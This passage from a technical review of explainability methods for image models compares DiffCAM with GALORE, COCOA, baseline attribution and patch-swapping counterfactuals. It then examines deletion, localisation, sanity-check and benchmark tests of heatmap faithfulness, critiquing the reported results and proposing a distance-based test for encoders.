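Li and colleagues evaluated their "why not" maps with a test from Wang and Vasconcelos's *Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (2023), which also introduced a competing method, GALORE. GALORE multiplies three heatmaps cell by cell. A cell stays bright if it supports the predicted class, gives little support to the rival class, and contributes to the model's confidence. Finer-CAM instead subtracts class weights before it makes a map. Neither method needs reference images to explain the target, though GALORE uses one picture of the rival class to make a second map with the roles of the classes reversed.

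The test uses CUB, in which people have marked the positions of 15 body parts and described attributes such as their colour. For every part and every pair of species, Wang and Vasconcelos compared the distribution of these attributes in the two species. They counted the 80% of cases with the least similar distributions as distinguishing parts. Each method then marks a region of about 2% of the picture, the size of one cell in a 7 by 7 grid. The test has three measures:

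- Precision is the share of the parts inside the region that distinguish the two species.
- Recall is the share of all the distinguishing parts that fall inside the region.
- Part overlap compares the regions on a picture of each species. It is the number of distinguishing parts inside both regions, divided by the number inside at least one.

The rival class is either a random species, to imitate a beginner's question, or the species a small network predicts, to imitate an expert's question about similar birds. The comparison includes CounteRGAN, which trains a generator to alter an image towards the rival class, and the patch-swapping method from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019).

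| Method | Random rival: precision | Recall | Part overlap | Similar rival: precision | Recall | Part overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CounteRGAN | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GALORE | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DiffCAM | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

DiffCAM has the best or joint best result on every measure except part overlap with a random rival, where CounteRGAN is slightly ahead. However, the precision figures for random rivals mean little. If Li and colleagues kept the 80% rule, a randomly chosen part would be a distinguishing one about 80% of the time, so all four methods are close to chance.

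The methods differ more clearly in recall. Each random pair has about 12 distinguishing parts, so DiffCAM's recall of 0.15 means its region contained nearly two of them, compared with about one for GALORE. But seven of the 15 parts (beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape and throat) are on the head and neck, so a method can gain recall just by marking the head.

DiffCAM's most convincing advantage over GALORE is its part overlap with similar rivals, 0.20 against 0.15. When the regions are larger, covering 20% of the picture, the overlap is 0.67 for DiffCAM and about 0.5 for GALORE on the same type of network.

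The figures for GALORE and for Goyal and colleagues' patch-swapping method are identical to the ResNet-50 results that *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) reported for GALORE's predecessor and the same patch-swapping method. Li and colleagues therefore probably copied them, so DiffCAM may have explained a differently trained network from the one the other two methods explained. The standard deviations for precision in *SCOUT* are 0.01 to 0.02, about as large as DiffCAM's lead over GALORE.

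The correct answers in this test come from descriptions of birds, not from the network's behaviour. A map can therefore score well by marking the parts a birdwatcher would mention, even if the classifier used something else.

### Comparing two groups of examples

DiffCAM compares one image with one group. Contrastive corpus attribution, or COCOA, which comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, compares the image with two. The user picks a corpus, such as pictures of dogs, and a foil, such as pictures of cats or a random sample of the training set. The quantity to explain is

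γ = (average cosine similarity to the corpus) − (average cosine similarity to the foil)

Lin and colleagues show that γ equals the inner product of the image's embedding, scaled to length 1, with a fixed direction. That direction is the average corpus embedding minus the average foil embedding, with each embedding scaled to length 1 before averaging. γ works like a linear classifier built from examples. Since it is a single differentiable number, Grad-CAM can explain it, although Lin and colleagues used methods that work on pixels.

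This direction is the same for every target, unlike DiffCAM's weights. Suppose the students who failed the language test average 40 in writing and 50 in reading, while those who passed average 70 in both. Before scaling to length 1, the direction from Pass to Fail is −30 for writing and −20 for reading. Writing therefore looks more important for every student, including the one whose only weakness is reading. The advantages are that the direction doesn't change with the quirks of a single photograph and doesn't require estimating a scatter matrix.

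COCOA can also pick up differences between scanners. If the corpus contains patients from scanner A with an average cloudiness of 3, and the foil contains healthy people from scanner B, the two groups differ by 2 in both channels. Without the scaling, cloudiness and the marker get equal weight, which is still misleading, but less so than DiffCAM's ratio of ten to one.

Lin and colleagues used 100 corpus images and 1,500 foil images drawn at random from the training set. Results were similar for any corpus of at least 20 images, and even a single image sometimes worked well. The size of the foil didn't seem to matter. These findings apply to averages, so they don't mean that 20 references are enough for DiffCAM's scatter matrix.

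To test the maps, the researchers blurred the most important pixels first and plotted the probability that a classifier gave to the corpus class. A smaller area under this curve is better. For SimCLR on ImageNet, with targets from the corpus class, the area was 0.126 for COCOA, 0.160 for RELAX and 0.268 for random maps. For bone X-rays with a different label from the corpus, it was 0.181 for COCOA, 0.433 for RELAX and 0.407 for random maps. RELAX did no better than random maps on the X-rays because it explains what makes an image similar to itself, not to the corpus.

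This is better evidence than a test on γ itself would be, because the explanation was not built from that classifier's output. The link to a decision is still indirect, because COCOA explains a classifier only to the extent that the classifier separates the same two groups in a similar direction.

With CLIP, a caption can replace each group of images. Lin and colleagues moved the highlight in one photograph from a bee to a flower by swapping the two captions, but they support this use only with example images. They also warn that the method cannot explain a corpus the model has learned nothing about. It will still produce a map, so the user should first check that the encoder separates the corpus from the foil.

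### Reference images as a baseline

Attribution from a baseline still uses the classifier. Integrated gradients often takes zero activation as the baseline, but Wang and Vasconcelos point out that the user defines it. It can just as well be the average of a reference group, like the Pass average in the student example.

After average pooling and one linear layer, the contribution of channel k to the score difference between classes a and b is

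(w_a,k − w_b,k)(z_k − μ_k)

If the references are pictures of species b with a mean of (2, 0, 1), the bird's three channels contribute 0, 3 and 0. The branch differs from the references too, but it contributes nothing because the classifier ignores it. The contributions add up to 3, which equals the change in the score difference from the reference average to the target.

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, use the same kind of baseline. The calculation starts with every feature at its baseline value, switches the features to the target's values one at a time, and records each change in the score. It then averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. In the earlier example of a score that levels off, whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. For a linear score, Shapley values and integrated gradients are identical. For other scores,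 exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of orders grows quickly with the number of features.

In a heatmap, the baseline also needs a value for every cell. One option is to subtract the feature maps of a reference image cell by cell. This can show where a feature is missing, which DiffCAM's map of the target cannot do. If a leaf hides the target's wing mark and the reference image has a wing-mark value of 4 in the top right cell, the a − b weight of 3 gives that cell a value of 3 × (0 − 4) = −12. But the location is correct only if the two birds are in the same position. Chest X-rays have a more consistent layout than photographs of birds, so the approach should suit them better.

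With this method, references from the wrong scanner can even be useful. If the classifier ignores the marker, the marker's contribution is zero with either reference group. If the classifier relies on the marker, references from scanner B reveal this, while matched references hide it because the marker doesn't differ between them and the image. Someone auditing a model should therefore try both groups. Suppressor variables still receive importance, as with any other baseline.

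### Swapping patches between images

Goyal and colleagues test directly which parts of a reference image would change the prediction. Their method needs a target image and one picture that the model assigns to the rival class:

1. Run both pictures through the network up to the last convolutional layer.
2. Copy the activations from one cell of the rival picture into one cell of the target, then run the remaining layers. Repeat this for every pair of cells, which means 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials on a 7 by 7 grid.
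3. Keep the swap that gives the rival class the highest probability, and look for another one until the prediction changes.

In the bird example, copying in one cell with the same body colour but no wing mark lowers the score for a from 8 to 6 and raises the score for b from 5 to 6, which removes a's lead of 3.

On CUB, changing a VGG-16 classifier's prediction took an average of 7.4 swaps when the new species was random and 5.3 when it was similar. Goyal and colleagues also found that the most important cell in the target was the same 78% of the time across different pictures of the same rival species, but only 42% across different species. So the choice of class matters more than the choice of picture, as it should, but one picture is not always enough.

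The method is tied to the model's decision because every step uses the classifier's actual output. However, a combination of cells from two pictures may not resemble any real image, and the classifier may respond to it unusually. In one example, the best swap replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs.

In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) addressed this by favouring swaps between matching body parts, which they identified with a separate encoder trained without labels. They also searched several pictures of the rival species. On CUB, the share of swaps between matching parts rose from 8.3% to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9.

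The extra pictures account for the fall in the number of swaps. With matching parts but only one rival picture, the classifier needed 6.8 swaps, more than the original method. Requiring matching parts makes the explanation easier to understand, but it can rule out the swaps that affect the classifier most.

Experiments that teach people to tell bird species apart modestly support these explanations. Students in Goyal and colleagues' study reached 78.8% accuracy with swapped regions as feedback, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with no explanation. The difference from Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance. *SCOUT* reported 95% accuracy, compared with 77% for people who saw the whole picture, but tested only one pair of species. When Vandenhende and colleagues tested 155 pairs, people reached 80.5% accuracy with the team's own method, 77.4% with *SCOUT*'s and 76.7% with the original patch swaps.

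The table compares what the methods need and how they relate to the model's decision.

| Method | What it needs | Tied to the model's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCAM | An encoder and one reference group | No, the weights come only from embeddings |
| COCOA | An encoder and two groups, or captions for CLIP | Only if the groups match the classifier's classes |
| GALORE | A classifier, a rival class and one picture of it | Yes, through the class probabilities |
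| Baseline attribution | A classifier and a reference image or group | Yes, the contributions add up to the change in score |
| Patch swaps | A classifier and at least one picture of the rival class | Yes, the swaps change the prediction |

More recent work mostly tries to control which parts of the image may change. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) criticises earlier patch-swapping methods for considering every cell of the feature map, and selects regions adaptively instead. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, use a generative model guided by the classifier to repaint a region and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The user can draw the region by hand.

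A constraint of this kind could also supply the link to the decision that DiffCAM lacks. A user could let the generator edit only the brightest region of a DiffCAM map and see whether the prediction can change. The user would need to compare the result with those for other regions of the same size, since a strong enough generator might change the prediction by editing almost any region.

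## Testing whether a map can be trusted

Researchers test heatmaps for different properties. Some tests measure whether the highlighted pixels affect the model's output, some compare the map with a region people have marked, and others check whether the map depends on the trained model at all. Eshghi and colleagues conclude in their August 2026 review that evaluation "remains fragmented". Papers use different layers, input sizes, thresholds and post-processing, so readers can rarely compare their numbers. Eshghi and colleagues ask researchers to list these settings in each paper, along with the exact output the map explains and any outside influence on the map, such as a text prompt.

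### Removing and restoring pixels

The deletion test measures how quickly a prediction collapses when the brightest parts of the heatmap disappear from the image:

1. Rank the pixels from brightest to darkest in the heatmap.
2. Remove the brightest few percent, for instance by painting them black, and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Continue until nothing is left, then measure the area under the curve of probabilities.

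A small area means the probability fell early. The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the brightest pixels first, so a large area is better.

The example of the bird on the branch shows how the deletion test ranks two maps. Removing a cell means setting all three feature maps to zero at that position. The class map for *a* ranks the top right cell first, then the top left, then the branch. DiffCAM's map, made with the four reference birds, also ranks the top right cell first but puts the branch ahead of the top left.

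| Cells removed | Probability of a, class map order | Probability of a, DiffCAM order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 11% | 47% |
| 3 | 21% | 49% |
| 4 | 33% | 33% |
| Area under the curve | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The class map clearly performs best, but its construction guarantees a good result because each cell already holds that position's share of the score for a. DiffCAM's map performs worse because it ranks the branch by how unusual it is rather than by its effect on the score.

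Deletion therefore favours maps built from the class score. Deletion is appropriate if the user wants to explain that score, but it is a poor way to rank methods that explain different quantities. Finer-CAM's relative drop similarly favours maps of score differences.

A good deletion result also doesn't prove that the model relied on the highlighted pixels in the original image. A picture with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the damage itself can lower the probability. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods, including a deliberately weak baseline that integrates gradients along random directions. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, this baseline had a deletion area of 0.082, about half of Grad-CAM's 0.165. But its insertion area was only 0.149, compared with 0.630 for Grad-CAM.

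The two tests probably disagree because the maps have different shapes. Pixel-level gradient maps are scattered, so deleting their brightest pixels damages textures all over the picture. Grad-CAM's map is one smooth patch, so deleting it leaves the rest of the picture intact, while restoring it shows a recognisable piece of the object. Comparing a coarse map with a pixel-level map on deletion alone is therefore misleading.

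ROAD (Remove and Debias) tries to limit the damage that removing pixels does to an image by replacing each one with the average of its neighbours. This avoids hard-edged black patches, but large gaps still become unnaturally smooth. Li and colleagues ran ROAD on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, replacing the top 25%, 50% and 75% of pixels and plotting the average drop in predicted probability. They describe DiffCAM as competitive with the other methods but do not claim that it is better.

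This is a respectable result for a method that never uses the classifier's weights. It shows that the regions DiffCAM highlights affect the classifier's output about as much as those other methods highlight. But the test is coarse, since its smallest step removes about 12 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid. Any map that covers the main object should do fairly well, so a good score is only weak evidence that DiffCAM picks out the right detail.

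### Overlap with marked regions

Localisation tests compare the heatmap with a box or outline drawn by a person. The simplest measure takes the pixels above some threshold and divides the area they share with the marked region by the total area the two cover, so the result depends on the threshold.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not depend on a single threshold. To compute it, evaluators lower the threshold step by step, each time recording precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region) and recall (the share of the marked region that the map highlights). A perfect map scores 1. A random map scores about the fraction of the picture that the marked region covers, so an AUPRC of 0.3 would be poor for a large dog but excellent for a tiny lesion.

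Li and colleagues used both measures on 500 ImageNet pictures, each with a single box that covered less than half the picture.

| Method | ResNet-50: overlap | ResNet-50: AUPRC | Inception-v3: overlap | Inception-v3: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.528 | 0.727 | 0.524 | 0.726 |
| Score-CAM | 0.511 | 0.709 | 0.564 | 0.771 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.447 | 0.634 | 0.524 | 0.726 |
| LayerCAM | 0.535 | 0.738 | 0.583 | 0.792 |
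| DiffCAM | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.583 | 0.794 |

DiffCAM and LayerCAM are effectively tied. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and ignores negative gradients. On these two networks, where every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, this is equivalent to Grad-CAM without the channels that lower the class score. As with ReLU, discarding negative evidence helps outline the object.

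The table has no confidence intervals, and DiffCAM's lead in AUPRC is only 0.003 on one network and 0.002 on the other. If the AUPRC of individual pictures had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of an average over 500 pictures would be about 0.009. A picture-by-picture comparison of the methods would be more precise, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

The XGrad-CAM results suggest that implementation details can change scores by more than DiffCAM's lead over LayerCAM. XGrad-CAM averages the gradients in each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, but gives more weight to cells with higher activations. When all the gradients in a map are equal, the two averages are the same, so both methods should give the same heatmap. Their results match on Inception-v3, but their AUPRC differs by 0.093 on ResNet-50, about 30 times DiffCAM's lead. The likely cause is a software setting or a different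 choice of layer.

#### Chest X-rays

DiffCAM has a larger lead on medical images. Li and colleagues built on a 2021 benchmark by Arun and colleagues, who examined whether saliency maps can be trusted to locate abnormalities. They trained one Inception-v3 network to recognise pneumonia and another to recognise pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They trained the networks using only a yes-or-no label for each X-ray. The test sets included 601 patients with pneumonia and 246 with pneumothorax.

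| Method | Pneumonia, AUPRC | Pneumothorax, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCAM | 0.492 | 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.467 | 0.076 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.466 | 0.076 |
| LayerCAM | 0.366 | 0.071 |
| Score-CAM | 0.328 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.317 | 0.063 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.174 | 0.072 |

The lead of 0.025 on pneumonia could well be real, but this table has no intervals either. The pneumothorax results are low for every method. Li and colleagues do not give the share of the image the marked regions cover, so it is hard to tell how far 0.093 is above chance. LayerCAM, which tied with DiffCAM on ImageNet, falls well behind Grad-CAM on pneumonia, so a ranking from photographs does not hold for X-rays.

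DiffCAM may have an advantage here because its references are healthy scans. Its weights therefore point from healthy to diseased, which is the distinction the radiologists marked. If the classifier relied on a scanner marker instead, a map from matched references could still highlight the pneumonia and score well. Better localisation makes DiffCAM more useful for finding disease, but it doesn't show that DiffCAM explains the classifier better.

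#### When the specialists and the model disagree

Low overlap between a map and human markings can mean that the map is wrong or that the model uses different evidence from people. One way to tell which is to treat the human markings as another heatmap and test their effect on the model too. *Explaining Visual-Language Foundation Models for Histopathology* (2026) does this for CONCH, PathGen and MUSK, three models that match images of tissue with text. The heatmaps explain the similarity score between image and text.

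The saliency maps overlapped little with the specialists' annotations, but they scored better than the annotations on Confidence Increase, a measure of how the model's confidence changes when only the selected region remains. This suggests that the overlap was low partly because the models rely on some regions that specialists would not mark, rather than only because the maps were poor.

The comparison gives the maps an advantage. P-IBISA, the method that produced them, treats the model as a black box, so it must build its maps from the model's outputs. Confidence Increase measures those same outputs. The specialists drew their outlines to label tissue, without reference to the models.

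### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. The first replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The cascading version starts at the output layer and works down until the whole network is random, while another version randomises each layer separately. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also mentions shuffling a layer's trained weights, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.

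The second test trains a new model on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. In the experiments, these models reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives similar maps for a model trained on shuffled labels and one trained on the correct labels, its maps do not explain how images relate to their labels.

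Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps barely changed even when every layer's weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

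After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of an Inception v3 network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed value, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, a change that absolute values alone would have hidden.

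The result also depends on the similarity measure. Under structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed. A likely reason is that the maps are smooth, since two enlarged 8 by 8 grids can look alike even when their bright spots differ. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that outcomes can also depend on how the weights are randomised. Anyone reporting that a method passed should therefore state both the similarity measure and the randomisation method.

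*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. It is far from sufficient. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random pattern would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern. Grad-CAM also passes, yet in the network with the invisible region it highlighted areas that could not affect the output.

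#### DiffCAM's result

Li and colleagues applied the cascading test to DiffCAM on a ResNet-50. The heatmap did not change when they randomised the classification head, the final layer that turns the embedding into class scores, but it changed strongly when they randomised the convolutional layers. They count this as a pass and conclude that DiffCAM is closely tied to the model's behaviour.

The first half of this result was guaranteed, because DiffCAM does not use the head. In the bird example, swapping the classifier's weights for a and b would change the prediction from a to b, but DiffCAM's map would stay the same. The map therefore explains the encoder's representation of the image, but not the prediction the head computes from it.

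Whether this result counts as a pass depends on what DiffCAM is used for. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a user can safely reject a method if it is insensitive to something the task depends on. By that rule, DiffCAM is unsuitable on its own for explaining why a classifier predicted class a rather than class b. It remains suitable for identifying what makes an image unusual in an encoder's representation, since a bare encoder has no classification head to randomise.

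For DiffCAM, randomising the reference images would be a more informative test to add. If a random group of images gives almost the same map as the chosen group, the user's intended comparison is not affecting the result. Eshghi and colleagues similarly recommend that papers on DiffCAM-like methods routinely test how sensitive the maps are to the reference set.

### Data with a known answer

Researchers can also build a task whose correct explanation they already know. They might generate images in which only one shape determines the label, then check whether the heatmap highlights that shape. The watermark pictures and synthetic data with suppressor variables described earlier are tests of this kind.

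Knowing how the data were made is not enough to know what the model learned. A classifier may ignore the intended shape and use something else that happens to predict the label, and a faithful map should then miss the "correct" region. Controlling the model too is safer, as in the experiment with the invisible region, where the model was known in advance to be unable to use some pixels.

Results on one artificial dataset may not hold on another. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic tasks with known explanations. Correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did, and quality fell as the number of features grew. They also warn that reliable results require running the experiment with several random seeds. Neighbouring pixels and the channels of a trained network are usually correlated, so a test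 with independent features would probably make a method look better than it is.

Li and colleagues do not report a test of this kind for DiffCAM, but one would be easy to set up. A researcher could paste a small object into some pictures, use other, unaltered pictures as references, and measure how often the map's brightest point falls on the object. Removing an object from the target picture while leaving it in the references would test the harder case of a missing feature. Both tests would also work on encoders without class scores.

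### The same method on different models

Most tests of a new method cover one or two networks, and the results may not hold for others. Kowsar and colleagues therefore compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base (a vision transformer trained on labelled images) and CLIP. They used ImageNet and ten medical datasets, and included only pictures that the model classified correctly. Grad-CAM was the only CAM method in the comparison.

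On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's insertion area was 0.630 for ResNet-50, 0.525 for ViT-Base and 0.384 for CLIP. It had the best insertion result on the first two models and the second best on CLIP. Insertion is measured with the model's own probability, so a less confident model gets a smaller area even if the map ranks the pixels equally well. The lower areas for ViT-Base and CLIP therefore don't necessarily mean that their maps are worse.

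The CLIP figure is especially hard to interpret. Kowsar and colleagues discarded CLIP's text encoder and computed the maps through the image encoder alone, but that encoder outputs an embedding, not class scores. They do not explain where the class probability came from. They may have computed text embeddings for the class names beforehand and used them as fixed class weights. They are less likely to have used a classifier trained on ImageNet, since they say they did no additional training for that dataset. Without this detail, nobody can reproduce the 0.384 or say exactly what the maps explained.

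The comparison of ViT-Base and CLIP in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* mixes the effect of training with that of resolution. The paper attributes the differences between the models to their training because, it says, both use the same ViT-B/32 design, with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. But its supplement lists a ViT-Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels for ImageNet. That model has a 14 by 14 grid of patches, while CLIP has a 7 by 7 grid.

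The supplement also ranks the 11 methods on each of six measures and averages the ranks. The table shows Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet and six of the medical datasets. A rank of 1 is best, and 6 is the middle.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Retina | 6.33 | 2.83 | 3.83 |
| Retinal layers (OCT scans) | 6.83 | 5.50 | 6.33 |
| Skin | 5.83 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
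| Breast ultrasound | 7.00 | 5.17 | 5.67 |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 5.67 | 6.00 | 6.83 |
| Abdominal CT (OrganAMNIST) | 8.50 | 6.67 | 4.00 |

Grad-CAM ranks lower on most of the medical datasets than on ImageNet, and much lower on abdominal CT with a ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that users should choose a method to suit their model and type of image. The advice is sensible, but problems with the measures make the exact ranks unreliable.

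Two of the six measures have identical values in the tables for every method. One is supposed to track the model's probability as highlighted regions are restored to a blurred picture, and the other is supposed to record whether the prediction is correct. They should not agree to three decimal places, so the average rank probably counts one measure twice. With a ResNet-50, both measures were also exactly 0.500 for Grad-CAM, with a spread of zero, on nine of the ten medical datasets. Because the value was the same for every picture, these measures couldn't distinguish good maps from bad ones on those datasets.

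The paper also gives two different average ranks for Grad-CAM on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, 2.67 in the main paper's summary table and 4.50 in the supplement. Recalculating the ranks from the supplement's measurements gives 4.50.

#### Stability

Sensitivity, one of the six measures, is how much a map changes when the picture changes very slightly. Lower is usually better, but a map that never changed would score a perfect zero and be useless. In the benchmark, a method that covers small squares of the picture in turn had a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50 and 0.467 on ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to the method's fixed procedure, but the procedure was the same on both models. Any map that responds to the picture should change at least a little, so the zero looks like an error.

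A map that changes under a disturbance can also be correct, if the model reacts to that disturbance. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar criticise existing measures for confusing fragile explanations with sensitive models, and count only disturbances that leave the prediction unchanged. This is an improvement, although the probabilities can still shift considerably without changing the top class. For an encoder without a classifier, one could instead require that the embedding barely change.

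### A test for encoders without class scores

DiffCAM's main attraction is that it works on models without class scores, but the evidence for it is weakest on those models. Li and colleagues show heatmaps for MoCo-v3 and DINO and report that DINO's are richer and more detailed. They conclude that DiffCAM faithfully reflects the difference between the two models, but they give no measurements for either. They also compare three classifiers, with accuracies of 68%, 76% and 84%, on a picture with several objects. They find that stronger models generally give better maps, but this too is based on how the maps look.

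The usual deletion test can't be used here, because an encoder without a classifier has no class probability to record. One could train a classifier on top of the encoder, as in the tests of COCOA, but the result would then also depend on that classifier.

A natural substitute is to record the target's distance from the reference group. This is an inference from DiffCAM's formula, and the test still needs to be tried on real models. It could work as follows:

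1. Split the references into two halves and make the heatmap with the first half.
2. Use the second half to measure the target's squared Mahalanobis distance from the group.
3. Replace the brightest region of the target with the matching region from reference images, and measure the distance again.
4. Repeat the replacement with random regions of the same size.

The map passes if replacing its bright regions brings the target closer to the group than replacing random regions does. Splitting the references keeps a map from passing because of quirks in the images that produced it.

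The replacement should come from the references because blank patches can increase the distance. In the bird example, the squared distance starts at 2. Setting the top right cell to zero removes the wing mark, but also half of the body colour, which had matched the references exactly. The squared distance rises to 6, so the test would wrongly count the brightest cell of DiffCAM's map as a mistake.

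If the reference birds are in the same position as the target, we can replace each cell's activations with the references' average at that cell. The table shows the squared distance after each step as we replace cells in the order of each of the two maps from the deletion example.

| Cells replaced | Class map order | DiffCAM order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
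| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.81 | 0.56 |

This time DiffCAM's map scores better, which is as predictable as the class map's better score on deletion, because DiffCAM's weights come from the same distance. Passing would show that the map correctly locates the features the encoder represents as unusual, but it would not connect those regions to any decision. The test would be most useful for comparing methods that all explain a difference from the same group, such as DiffCAM with different values of λ.

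A small λ could also distort the test, because a faint seam around a replaced patch may shift the embedding in a direction where the references don't vary, and that shift could outweigh the real difference. A large λ, or the ordinary distance between the embeddings, would be safer. The researcher should also replace patches in a few held-out reference images to measure how much distance the editing adds by itself. The method will probably suit chest X-rays better than photographs, because the matching region is easier to find.

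The test can detect a missing feature, which the heatmap cannot. In the earlier example where a leaf covers the wing mark, DiffCAM highlights only the branch, and the squared distance from the group is 5. Replacing both branch cells lowers the distance to 4. Replacing the dark top right cell instead restores the wing mark and lowers the distance to 1.
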